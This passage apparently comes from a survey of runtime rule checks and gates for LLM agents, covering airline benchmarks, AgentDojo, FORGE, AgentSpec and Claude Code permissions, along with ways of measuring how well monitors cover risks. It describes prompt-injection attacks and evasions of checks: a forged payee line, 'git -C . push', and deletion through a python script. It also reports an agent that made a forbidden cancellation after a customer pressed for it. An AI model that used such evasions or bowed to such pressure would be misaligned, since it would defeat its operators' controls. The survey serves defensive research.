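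A lie about the reason for cancelling is harder to catch. The insurance covers only some reasons, and the airline's database can't show whether a customer is ill. The airline rules in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) take the reason from what the customer writes, so a customer who invents a covered reason could pass the check.

### When a gate crashes or the agent insists

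The four gates are *fail-open*, meaning that if a gate crashes, the software records the error and lets the call proceed. Reddy and colleagues chose this so that bugs in the gates wouldn't block legitimate requests. A *fail-closed* gate blocks the call whenever it can't complete its test. The panda in openpilot starts out similarly, sending nothing until openpilot selects a safety mode.

If a reservation has no booking date, perhaps because the airline imported it from an older system, the subtraction in the 24-hour test crashes and a fail-open gate lets the agent cancel the ticket. Such crashes are most likely with unusual records, which may also be the ones that confuse the model. The gates are therefore guaranteed to block known violations only if they run without errors.

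Failing closed seems better for a real airline, at least for cancellations and refunds. Having to wait for staff is annoying for the customer but easy to put right, while the airline may already have resold a seat that was cancelled by mistake. The argument is weaker for an urgent change an hour before departure.

A designer faces a similar choice when the gate works but no rule covers the request. FORGE, which Palumbo and colleagues built, blocks a call if any rule forbids it. Otherwise, it allows the call if a rule permits it. If no rule does either, FORGE follows a default that the operator sets.

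The agent may also repeat a call after a rejection. JevAct, the system in *Think Before You Act* (2026), sends a proposed change back at most twice and then lets the next proposal through unchecked, so the agent can't get stuck. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of their gate that rejected a forbidden call once, with the reason, but allowed it if the agent repeated it. In 100 conversations, this version let through eight repeated calls that still broke a rule, six of them cancellations. In one case, the customer claimed that a colleague had already promised the cancellation, and the agent wrote, "I will proceed with the cancellation as a goodwill gesture". The version that always blocked forbidden calls let none of them through.

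### Results with gpt-4o-mini and gpt-5.2

Reddy and colleagues ran all 50 airline tasks five times each, with and without the gates. A second language model played the customer. A run counted as a success if it passed the benchmark's own scoring, which depends on the final state of the database.

With gpt-4o-mini, the gates raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, a gain of 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 21.2). They also made the agent more consistent, increasing the number of tasks it solved in all five runs from four to 13 out of 50. In a replication with 15 new runs per task, the success rate rose from 30.8% to 43.1%.

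The replication makes luck an unlikely explanation for the improvement, but it used the same 50 tasks, so it doesn't show how well the gates would handle new ones. In the original results, the runs with gates had 31 more successes than the runs without them. Six of those came from tasks in which no gate ever fired, so the gates can't have caused them. These six amount to 2.4 percentage points, which indicates how large the chance variation is.

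The stronger gpt-5.2's success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6% with the gates. This result is much less certain, because the confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points and there was no replication. In three tasks where the gates fired, gpt-5.2 did worse than it did without gates.

### Which gates were right

Reddy and colleagues audited the gates by comparing each blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution. They counted a block as correct if the reference solution also avoided the action. The audit pooled several runs and included a fifth gate, on changes to basic economy tickets, that wasn't in the final set.

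| Gate | Firings | Correct | Precision | Change in success when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 | 100% | −2 points |
| Read before write | 90 | 70 | 78% | +3 points |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% | +3 points |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 83% | +6 points |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% | +4 points |

Reddy and colleagues conclude that the cancellation gate accounted for almost all of the gain. This is plausible, since it made 161 of the 257 correct blocks and was the only gate whose removal lowered success. But removing it lowered success by only two points, which is far less than the total gain and could be due to chance. Running the agent with only that gate would measure its contribution directly.

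The perfect score is also weaker evidence than 161 independent firings would be, because the firings came from repeated runs of the same few dozen tasks and an agent can trigger a gate several times in one conversation. In task 39, the agent kept triggering a gate instead of finding another solution, and it failed the task all five times.

The baggage gate was wrong in 40 of its 42 firings, so if an airline used it, most of the changes it blocked would be ones customers were entitled to. These errors also weaken the evidence that gpt-5.2 still attempts forbidden changes. The gates fired in 43 of that model's 250 gated runs, which Reddy and colleagues take as proof of such attempts, but some of those firings may have been false blocks. Mistakes by the read-before-write gate matter less because the agent can look up the record and try again.

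### The rule or the second chance

A rejection also gives the agent a reason and another try, which alone might explain the gain. *Think Before You Act* tested this with GPT-4.1 and JevAct, a system that combines code checks with questions about the conversation. A language model writes the code in advance from the policy, and a smaller model answers the questions during each run. GPT-4.1 solved 50% of the airline tasks without checks, and the same share when the software sent back every proposed change once, whether or not it broke a rule. It solved 68% with the code checks alone and 72% with the full system. Each figure comes from a single run of 50 tasks, so the four-point difference is weak evidence that the questions help, but the 18-point gain with the code checks is hard to attribute to the second chance.

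For the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, however, sending back every change helped as much as the full system did, raising the share of tasks it solved in all three runs from 32% to 42%. It seems that some models can get the same benefit just from being asked to check their changes again.

### Newer models

Both models that Reddy and colleagues tested are now old, and other studies have since run similar gates on the same airline with newer models. The next table gives the average success rate per run, sorted by how well the agent did without a gate. Each study used its own rules and simulated customer, so only comparisons within a row are reliable.

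| Agent | Study | Without gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | Reddy and colleagues | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Zhang and colleagues | 39.0% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | *Think Before You Act* | 52.0% | 65.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | *Think Before You Act* | 56.7% | 58.0% |
| gpt-5.2 | Reddy and colleagues | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Zhang and colleagues | 73.0% | 75.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (average) | Palumbo and colleagues | 74.7% | 81.5% |
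| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | *Think Before You Act* | 77.3% | 80.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | *Think Before You Act* | 79.3% | 84.0% |

The gains are mostly smaller for agents that do well on their own. With 50 tasks, gains of a few points could be due to chance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, improved on average, but the number of tasks it solved in all three runs fell slightly.

Zhang and colleagues offer a good explanation, which is that a gate can help only if the agent tries something a rule forbids. When they checked the conversations run without a gate, at least one of their 16 rules would have fired in 24 of 100 for Qwen3-235B but only 7 of 200 for Qwen3.6-35B. Size doesn't explain the difference, because the smaller Qwen3.5-9B would have triggered a rule in only 3 of 100. When Qwen3.6-35B failed, it usually chose the wrong flight, payment method or passenger details for a change the policy allowed,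 which no eligibility rule can detect.

More capable models still break rules, though less often. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reports 25 to 29 violations over the 50 tasks for GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, and 11 for Claude Opus 4.6. Its rules also cover skipped steps, such as cancelling a reservation without first checking whether the customer has already flown part of it, so some of these violations may have done no damage.

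SOTERIA has the agent write a plan, verifies the plan before any tool runs, and then checks each call. It reduced the number of violations to zero for every model, but this was guaranteed because the same rules blocked calls and defined violations. The change in task completion is more informative. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of the tasks with SOTERIA and 64% without it. Much of that gain may come from the plan, which gives the agent a way to continue after a rejection.

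### Why gates added little in the online shop

τ²-bench also has an online shop, whose tools enforce many of their own rules. Its cancellation tool checks that the order is still pending and that the reason is valid, and returns an error if not. The agent learns of the mistake immediately, and the database stays correct.

A gate in front of such a tool repeats a check that the tool already makes. When Reddy and colleagues tried gates on eight of the shop's tasks, successes fell from 40 to 37 out of 64. The drop is small enough to be chance, but a bug contributed by making the gates block corrected calls that the tool would have accepted. Palumbo and colleagues found a gain of 1.1 points in the shop, compared with 6.8 at the airline.

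The shop's tools don't enforce every rule. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports that a smaller open-weight agent broke an encoded policy clause in 30.8% of the changes it made there. Still, the best place for a rule such as "only pending orders can be cancelled" is inside the tool, where it applies to every program and employee that uses it. A separate gate makes more sense when the company can't change the tool or when the rule applies only to the agent.

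### A study in which gates made no clear difference

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 conversations at the same airline and shop and found no significant effect from gates. The study was mainly about how to tell whether an agent has done its job. A benchmark can compare the final database with an answer key, but a company usually doesn't have one, so it may ask another language model to judge the conversation.

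The judge, gpt-4.1-mini, reached the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged a conversation twice. But it agreed with the answer key in only 56.2% of cases, mostly because it passed conversations that had failed. Two people labelled 120 of the conversations and confirmed 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change. gpt-4.1-mini passed all 11, and a much stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed six. When GPT-5.6 Sol also received the policy document, it caught all 11 but failed 40 of the 55 conversations in which the agent had done everything right.

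A simple rule did better. It compared whether the task called for a database change with whether one happened, and it caught all 11 while failing only two of the 55. But the rule needs part of the answer key. Im suggests that a company could specify whether to expect a change for each type of request, but this wouldn't work for cancellations, which are sometimes allowed and sometimes not. The judges' poor results support the claim that these violations are silent, since even a capable model can read the whole conversation and miss them.

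The gates in this study used a language model instead of hand-written rules. Before each change, they prompted gpt-4.1-mini with the policy and a shortened version of the conversation to judge whether the change was justified. In the strictest setting, the agent had two chances to correct a rejected change. If both failed, the software blocked the change and ended the conversation.

Without gates, the agents made forbidden changes in 19.3% of airline conversations and 0.8% of shop conversations. With the strictest gates, the number of airline conversations with forbidden changes fell from 31 to 24 out of 150 for gpt-4.1-mini and stayed at 27 for gpt-4.1. In the shop, the gates seemed to make gpt-4.1 worse. Seventeen conversations that succeeded without the gates failed with them, and only four changed the other way. None of the differences between runs with and without gates was significant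 after correction for the number of tests.

### Whether the two studies conflict

The two results don't conflict, because they come from different kinds of gate. Reddy and colleagues used code that read the database, while Im's verifier was a language model that read a summary containing only the first 800 characters of each message. In one conversation in the shop, the order's status began at character 950 of a tool's result, so the verifier never received it and rejected a legitimate change five times.

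The type of gate is a more likely explanation than the choice of agent. Im tested GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, and in *Think Before You Act* GPT-4.1 improved by 18 points with code checks alone. When JevAct used only the smaller model's answers about the conversation, without the code, the gain was 7 points, though this comparison comes from single runs.

Im counted forbidden changes, with three runs per task for each model and setting, while Reddy and colleagues counted completed tasks, with five runs and then 15. Three runs are too few to tell whether a fall from 31 to 24 is real, but enough to detect a gate that works almost perfectly, because a fall from 31 to zero would have been significant even after the correction. The null result is therefore good evidence that this verifier let most forbidden changes through, but it is little evidence about gates that read the booking date from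 the database.

On the shop tasks, both studies found slightly worse results with gates, and both found bugs in the gates themselves. Zhang and colleagues used an easy test that can find such bugs before customers do. They ran all 49 changes in the benchmark's reference solutions through their 16 airline rules, which blocked none of them. A new set of rules, which a language model wrote from the same policy document in an earlier version of their rule format, blocked 10 of the 49.

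## How much of an agent's policy can be written as rules

The four airline gates enforce only a small part of the airline's policy document, and each is a separate piece of Python. To enforce the whole document in code, a company would need a common way to write rules and would have to find out which requirements can be tested in code.

### AgentSpec's three-part rules

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, propose a small language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, which is the event that activates it, a condition and an enforcement action. One of their examples is for an agent that can move money:

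```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

Suppose a user whose son is called Bob types "transfer $100 to Bob". The agent proposes a transfer, which triggers the rule before any money moves. The exclamation mark means "not", so the condition holds only if the recipient is not a family member. If the agent picks the son, the condition fails and the transfer goes through. If it picks a new colleague who is also called Bob, the condition holds, and the software pauses until the user approves or cancels. A rule can also stop the agent, run a preset action or make the language model reconsider.

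The rule is easy to read, but `is_to_family_member`, a Python function that somebody has to write, does most of the checking. If the function only looks for the name "Bob" in a list of relatives, the money can still go to the colleague. It has to compare account numbers, and someone has to keep the list up to date.

Wang and colleagues tested their rules on three kinds of agent. They gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories, such as copying sensitive files. The agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of these attempts (79%). Most of the misses were in two categories where the agent's code didn't contain the flaw the instructions asked for. Without those categories, the share is 91%, which fits the "over 90%" in the abstract. The rules sent flagged programs to a person for review instead of blocking them. Wang and colleagues reviewed the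 333 programs themselves and judged 58 of them, about one in six, to be harmless.

For household robots, 12 rules covered 250 hazardous tasks. The rules cut the share of these tasks that the robot carried out from up to 79% in a category to zero, while completion of safe tasks fell only from 58.62% to 54.26%. One rule covered 96 hazards by allowing the robot to pour liquid only onto listed items that may get wet, such as houseplants. For driving, six rules prevented failures in all eight scenarios, including running a red light and getting stuck behind a parked vehicle. Checking a condition took one to three milliseconds for the coding agent and the robot, whose tasks took many seconds.

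### Rules that fit the test

The perfect scores are less impressive because the rule writers knew what the tests contained. Wang and colleagues worked from detailed descriptions of the risks and wrote 25 rules for the 25 categories of risky code. The driving rules came from an earlier project on repairing driving software, which also supplied the eight scenarios. The results show that the language can express these rules but provide little evidence about hazards nobody anticipated. In RoboSafe's tests, which used the same household benchmark, AgentSpec let through about two-thirds of the unsafe tasks.

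Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, write rules. For the coding agent and the robot, they gave it a tenth of the risky cases as examples and tested its rules on the rest, which is fairer. For driving, they gave it no examples.

| Agent | Hand-written rules | o1's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | flagged 79% of attempts to run code | caught 87.26% of risky code |
| Household robot | stopped every hazard | 95.56% precision, 70.96% recall |
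| Driving | prevented 8 of 8 failures | prevented 5 of 8 |

The robot's precision and recall figures may be swapped. Recall, or coverage, is the share of hazards that the rules block. Wang and colleagues give 95.56% as precision but also describe it as the share of risky cases stopped, which would be recall. They add that the benchmark's safe tasks allowed them to calculate recall, but safe tasks are needed for precision, not recall. If the labels are right, o1's rules missed 29% of hazards. If the figures are swapped, the rules missed 4% of hazards, but 29% of their blocks were false.

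One of o1's rules recognised only the sensitive files named in its examples and missed similar ones. Another banned pouring altogether, so the robot couldn't water a plant. For driving, o1 wrote a rule that stopped the car suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five metres, whereas the hand-written rule adjusted the following distance smoothly. A current model would probably write better rules, but the instruction behind the pouring ban, "do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results", is too vague for anyone to turn into a good rule.

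### How many requirements are precise enough

Benchmarks for tool-using agents often leave safety requirements vague or unstated. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviews 80 benchmarks that test such agents' safety or security. Of these, 49 give the agent no safety instructions. In one of the 49, the agent is supposed to refuse to forge a passport but is never told that safety comes before obedience. Another 19 give only a general goal, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. Together these two groups make up 85% of the benchmarks. Only seven state requirements that someone could verify from the agent's actions, and Hong and colleagues could not classify the other five.

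A benchmark that leaves its requirements unstated can also be inconsistent. In a test for sales agents, the correct response to "Considering recent discussions, should this lead be considered qualified?" is to refuse on privacy grounds. The correct response is to answer when the same question begins "After assessing recent discussions", so no rule could satisfy both cases.

The 85% figure applies to what researchers test, and companies may write more precise policies. Some benchmarks may also leave out instructions on purpose to test a model's judgement, but a company can't build a check from such benchmarks.

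Hong and colleagues then went sentence by sentence through the policies of three agents with narrow jobs. The airline agent and an in-car voice assistant already had written policies, but an assistant for medical records had none, so language models wrote one.

| Agent | Requirements | Code can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| In-car assistant | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 (60%) |
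| All | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Of the 93 enforceable requirements, 88 (95%) need only simple code. Most often, the code checks a tool call's arguments, such as whether a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. In other cases, it asks the user for confirmation instead of relying on the model to do so, or sends a fixed message in place of one the model wrote. The remaining five, all medical, require the software to track the order of events or the flow of information.

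The 74% depends heavily on the medical policy. For the two policies that came with their benchmarks, the share is 86%. But Hong and colleagues didn't implement ten of the medical rules they counted as enforceable, because these need expert knowledge, such as the right dosage unit for each drug. The figure also gives every written requirement the same weight, regardless of how much harm a violation could do, so a rule about tone counts as much as a rule about the wrong medication.

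### Violations and task success

Hong and colleagues measured how often agents break the enforceable requirements by running the agents with the full policy in their instructions, first without the rules and then with them.

| Agent and model | Tasks with a violation, no rules | Task success, no rules | Task success, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
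| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records, GPT-5, manipulative user | 62% | not measured | not measured |

With the rules, violations fell to zero in every row, but this was certain in advance, as it was for SOTERIA. The car benchmark's own measure of policy compliance, which relies partly on a language model as judge, rose from 83% to 97%. This is better evidence that the rules improved behaviour.

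Task success rose in all four comparisons. The gains for the in-car and medical assistants are too large to be explained by chance, but both airline gains could be chance because there were only 50 tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest the same explanation as for the airline gates, that a blocked agent receives the reason and can try something else. The results are at least evidence against the common worry that such rules make an agent less useful.

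### The other quarter

Some of the 33 requirements that code can't enforce are about the agent's manner. For example, the medical assistant must remain neutral, and code can't check that from its tool calls.

Other rules forbid the agent to make things up. The airline's agent may pass on only information that came from the user or a tool, but code can't reliably tell whether a sentence follows that rule. A gate on tool calls can't stop a false statement in a reply, and such a statement can be expensive even when the agent changes no records. Hong and colleagues cite Air Canada, which had to pay a customer in 2024 after its chatbot misled them.

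A third group prescribes steps in a conversation. For example, the airline's agent should ask for the customer's details before the trip details, and it asks both questions in ordinary text. Applying the rest requires common sense. The agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, so someone has to decide what counts as asking.

A company can sometimes rewrite such a requirement so that code can enforce it. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is the word "compensation". This rule is precise, but it would block compensation for a passenger who asks for "something for my ruined holiday". To enforce the order of questions, the company could split the booking among several agents that each handle one step, but this means redesigning the system. For the remaining requirements, Hong and colleagues recommend using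 language models as judges, and accept that these will make mistakes.

### What information a rule needs

Even a precise requirement can be impossible to enforce if the software doesn't record the facts needed to check it. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) divides rules into four classes that differ in the information they need.

| What the rule tests | Example | Information needed |
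|---|---|---|
| The current call | no transfer above $1,000 | the call's arguments |
| Earlier events | transfers only to payees already in the account's records | previous calls and results |
| Time between events | no data export unless the user consented in the past 24 hours | reliable times |
| The meaning of text | no harmful advice in an email | a judgement about the text |

Two recordings of a banking agent show why the current call is often not enough. In both, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the harmless run, the inbox contains an invoice from a supplier, and the money goes to an account that also appears in the past transactions. In the other, an attacker has sent an email with the instruction to "pay the March difference", and the money goes to an account that appears only in that email. A transfer to a stranger's account looks like any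 other transfer until the software compares the payee $p$ with earlier results:

$$\text{transfer}(p) \land \neg\,\text{seen\_before}(p) \Rightarrow \text{flag}.$$

Kekatos and colleagues applied this rule to recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads. On the banking agent, the rule about known payees caught 70.0% of the successful attacks and flagged 6 of 25 harmless runs. A cruder rule, which flagged every transfer that lacked prior approval, caught 79.2% of the attacks but flagged 11 of the harmless runs.

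Rules that require approval did badly on AgentDojo because its user writes one message and can't approve anything afterwards, so the rules flag every risky action. Across all of AgentDojo's settings, five general rules of this kind flagged 70.1% of successful attacks and 29.3% of harmless runs. Approval rules could work much better in the airline and shop benchmark, where a customer keeps replying. In recordings from an earlier version of that benchmark, 52.5% of the conversations contained explicit permission before the agent changed a record.

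A rule about earlier events also depends on a trustworthy record of them. Kekatos and colleagues added a single line, formatted like account data, that named the attacker as a payee. The software then accepted the attacker as known in 94% of the runs it had previously flagged. Malicious text in the inbox can therefore defeat the rule as well as manipulate the agent. When the software accepted payees only from the results of lookups the agent had actually made, the trick never worked, and the rule still caught as many attacks as before. An attacker who controlled the lookup tool could still get past the rule.

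The evidence for timed rules is much more limited. Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own logs because none of the three attack benchmarks they examined records times. Their software correctly accepted an export 12 hours after consent and flagged one after 48 hours. This shows that such rules can be written and run, but not how much harm they would prevent.

Rules are more firmly limited when a policy requires judging text. In a benchmark of attacks built from chains of innocent-looking calls, about 29% of the cases depended on the content of text, such as a harmful message. A rule can flag the sending of the message, but not what makes it harmful.

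### Following data through an agent's history

FORGE, the system that Palumbo and colleagues tested at the airline, extends rules about earlier events by recording what each event may depend on. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise a supplier's document and email the summary, but the document contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to an outside address. The agent reads the document, opens a confidential file and prepares an email to that address.

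Each step might be legitimate in another task, so a rule about the current call could stop the leak only by banning all external email. FORGE instead labels the supplier's document "untrusted" and the confidential file "secret". Anything that depends on a labelled event gets the same label, however many steps lie between them. The rule for an action $a$ is then short:

$$\text{external\_email}(a) \land \text{untrusted}(a) \land \text{secret}(a) \Rightarrow \text{block}.$$

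In a small test, GPT-4.1-mini had instructions not to leak data but sent top-secret plans to the attacker in all five trials. With this rule, it never sent them and still completed a harmless email task all five times.

The main weakness is that nobody can tell which parts of a conversation influenced a model's next message, so FORGE treats all of them as influences. An agent that has read the supplier's document and a secret file can't write to the supplier, even just to confirm that Thursday suits everyone.

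This caution also stops agents from completing many harmless tasks. On AgentDojo, GPT-4o completed 83.7% of harmless tasks and 14.1% of attacks succeeded when the only defence was to repeat the user's request after each batch of tool results. Adding a strict policy based on such labels cut successful attacks to 0.6%, but completion fell to 33.2%. A finer policy checks whether the user asked for the action and where details such as the recipient came from. With it, 0.9% of attacks succeeded and completion was 62.5%, still about a quarter lower than without either policy. The airline rules caused no such loss, probably because they block specific forbidden changes rather than everything that suspicious data might have influenced.

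FORGE can also enforce rules about meaning, but only by calling a language model. In one demonstration, a manager's assistant asks another agent when a colleague is free. The first reply mentions doctor's appointments and a family dinner. A language model finds that the reply gives reasons as well as times, so FORGE rejects it, and the second reply gives only the times. As in RoboSafe, the rule is exact but a learned component supplies the fact it depends on. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that a cleverly worded reply could evade the check.

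### Agents that can run any command

The airline agent in Hong and colleagues' tests has 16 tools, so an engineer can decide what each one may do. A coding agent usually has a command line, a single tool that can run any program with any options. In the medical tests, the agent broke a rule in 39% of tasks when it could write its own web requests. Giving it eight specific tools instead cut this to 23%, even without added checks, but also lowered task success from 64% to 59%.

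Rules about history can still help a coding agent. In another demonstration, FORGE blocks `git push`, the command that publishes code, until every edit has been followed by passing security scans. The agent wrote a search function that passed the ordinary tests but would have let attackers run their own database commands. FORGE blocked the push, the scanner found the flaw, and the agent fixed it. But in this demonstration FORGE recognised the push by finding "git push" in the command. If that is the whole test, the equivalent `git -C . push` would get past it.

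Anthropic uses this command as a warning in its documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent. Users can write "deny" rules that block a command, "ask" rules that require the user's approval and "allow" rules that let the command run without asking. The software applies them in that order, so a narrow exception can't override a broad ban. If a user denies every command that starts with `aws`, a rule that allows the harmless `aws s3 ls` has no effect. The software enforces these rules regardless of any justification in the model's output.

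The software checks each part of a combined command separately, so permission for one program doesn't extend to a second program joined to it with `&&`, and a ban applies if any part matches. Commands that match no rule need manual approval by default, according to Anthropic's security guidance, so the system fails closed, unlike the airline gates.

But the rules compare text, and the same action can be written in many ways. Anthropic says that a rule for a command "isn't a security boundary around the program". An "allow" rule can also permit far more than its author intended. For example, `devbox run *` lets the agent run any program inside a development environment, including `rm`, which deletes files.

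Suppose a user has denied an agent `rm *`, the usual command for deleting files, and allowed `find *` and `python *`. The user asks the agent to clear out old build files, and it mistakenly tries to delete the user's home folder.

| Command | Result when the agent normally asks for approval |
|---|---|
| `rm -rf ~` | blocked |
| `cd build && rm -rf ~` | blocked, because one part matches |
| `find ~ -delete` | the user must approve, because the software treats deletion with `find` as a special case |
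| `python cleanup.py`, a script that deletes the folder | runs, because the command's text doesn't show what the script does |

The ban on `rm` is fairly robust for the commands it matches. Anthropic says it holds even in a mode that skips approval prompts. Even without the ban, custom code that approves commands automatically couldn't approve `rm -rf ~`, but neither protection helps with the Python script.

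A sandbox would help because it restricts what a program can do, rather than how someone writes the command. According to the University of Vermont's guidance for Claude Code, the operating system enforces the sandbox's file limits on each command and every program it starts. If the sandbox allows changes only inside the project folder, all four commands leave the rest of the home folder intact. The agent could still delete the project itself, since it needs permission to change those files to do its work.

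## How the coverage of checks has been measured

Most of the checks described so far come with a percentage that could be mistaken for a measure of safety. comma's tests run 100% of the lines in openpilot's safety code, and code can enforce 74% of the requirements in three agents' policies. The first figure is a share of lines of code and the second is a share of policy sentences, so they have little in common, and neither is based on a count of harmful outputs.

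| Yardstick | Example | What it leaves unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of checking code tested | 100% for the safety code in *opendbc* | wrong limits and missing rules |
| Injected faults caught | over 99% for the best insulin monitor with OpenAPS | faults that nobody injected, and how often each fault occurs in real use |
| Precision of alarms | 100% for one airline gate and 5% for another, in the audit by Reddy and colleagues | errors that raise no alarm |
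| Accidents prevented | 19.17% to 100% for the same braking rule with false distances, in the simulations by Chen and colleagues | needless interventions, and situations outside the test |
| Written requirements enforced | 74% across the three policies that Hong and colleagues examined | harms the policy omits, and whether each rule is correct |

Line coverage is the easiest of these measures to collect and the least informative about safety. Paul and Holmes (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Kill Scores*, measured how much it misses in ten popular open-source Java libraries. They used a language model to extract 20,729 expected behaviours from the documentation and code, and to find which ones the existing tests verified. The tests left at least 17.5% of them unverified. For example, one function is documented as returning an empty array, and as returning the same array every time. Its only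 test runs every line but checks only that the array is empty. Such gaps appeared in 38.2% of the functions with perfect line coverage.

Mutation testing, which measures how many deliberately added errors the tests catch, is stricter but has a similar weakness, because errors can't be added to code that doesn't exist. Paul and Holmes found gaps in 29.6% of the functions whose tests caught every added error. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.11 between line coverage and the share of added errors caught. Almost all the test suites had line coverage near 100%, so line coverage could hardly distinguish good suites from bad ones. None of this software was safety code, and comma's tests, which try many values on both sides of a limit, may well be better than average.

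The share of requirements enforced can also mislead because it can include rules that don't work. Yu and colleagues had a language model turn an airline's policy into rules. The policy required the agent to authenticate the customer before any action, but the resulting rule blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools needed for authentication. The requirement would count as enforced, but the agent could never have started work. Yu and colleagues repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate airline rules based on simple automatic tests, such as whether a rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it.

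### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three measures that together account for missed failures and false blocks. *Safety gain* is the harm a check removes, *residual hazard* is the harm that remains, and *availability cost* is the useful operation lost because of the check.

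To calculate them, engineers give each test output a safety score $S$ and a mission score $M$, which reflect what happens after the system acts on it. They compare the learned component alone, the component with the check, and an imaginary component that is always right. Over $n$ outputs,

$$\text{SG} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(S_i^{\text{checked}} - S_i^{\text{alone}}\right),$$

$$\text{RH} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(S_i^{\text{perfect}} - S_i^{\text{checked}}\right),$$

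$$\text{AC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(M_i^{\text{alone}} - M_i^{\text{checked}}\right).$$

In the simplest version, every error has equal weight. $S$ is 0 when a harmful output takes effect and 1 otherwise, and $M$ is 0 when the check blocks an acceptable output and 1 otherwise. Suppose a component produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful, and a check rejects 80, of which 60 are harmful. Then

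$$\text{SG} = \frac{60}{1000} = 0.06, \quad \text{RH} = \frac{40}{1000} = 0.04, \quad \text{AC} = \frac{20}{1000} = 0.02.$$

The coverage of this check is 60% and its precision is 75%. A check that rejected 80 outputs at random would catch about eight harmful ones, for a safety gain of 0.008 and an availability cost of 0.072. This baseline is useful because any check can reach high coverage by rejecting a large share of all outputs.

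Equal weights are rarely realistic. Suppose ten of the 100 harmful outputs would injure someone and have a weight of 1, while the other 90 would only scratch the paint and have a weight of 0.1. Two checks with the same coverage of 60% can then differ in how much harm they prevent. A check that catches all ten injuries and 50 scratches has a safety gain of 0.015 and leaves a hazard of 0.004. One that catches 60 scratches and no injuries has a safety gain of 0.006 and leaves a hazard of 0.013.

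Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the hazard of the component alone, which is 0.10 in the example with equal weights. The sum must therefore be the same for every check tested on the same outputs, so readers can use it to find mistakes in published results quickly. When Salvi and colleagues compared five monitors for an object detector, the sums ranged from 0.40 to 0.47, so small differences between their monitors mean little. A monitor that raised alarms at random, with a safety gain of 0.20 and an availability cost of 0.24, did about as well as a trained decision tree.

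Salvi and colleagues' monitor, which learns readable rules about driving conditions, had a safety gain of 0.0175, the lowest of the five monitors compared. The gain was zero when they counted only missed objects that could lead to a crash with a stopped car. These figures don't support their conclusion that it increased safety more than its rivals. Its advantage was that it reduced availability very little, because it rarely raised an alarm.

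### Errors caught and accidents prevented

The same check can score well or badly depending on what is measured. Guerin and colleagues show this with a simulated car that brakes for pedestrians. Its monitor has two hand-written parts, one for low image contrast and one for objects that suddenly appear in front of the car. The team ran 53 simulations in which a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, mostly with the camera image disturbed, for example by smoke, rain or noise.

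| What the scores count | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by the pedestrian detector | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents, and time spent driving | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor removed three-quarters of the hazard with little lost driving time when hazard was counted by errors, but when it was counted by accidents, the monitor removed half and kept the car from driving for most of the test. The accident figures come from only eight accidents, of which the monitor prevented four. The figure of 0.800 for lost driving time is also partly an artefact of the simulation, in which a car that stopped for an alarm stayed stopped until the end, so one false alarm near the start could take up almost a whole run. But the figure based on errors is too low, because a real car that brakes for a moment loses more than one video frame of driving.

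A false block can do harm that a count of errors doesn't measure. In another test, Guerin and colleagues studied a drone that has lost its position and looks for a safe place to land. If the monitor rejects every candidate site, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor, which runs a neural network on a sharper image of each site, caught 80.5% of the dangerous ones. When they scored the place where the drone would come down, the monitor removed only about a third of the hazard, because it sometimes rejected a good site when there was no other.

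### Three monitors for finding a runway

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) applied the three figures to a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained it on synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway, reported one that wasn't there or drew its box too inaccurately. This happened in 20.2% of the images.

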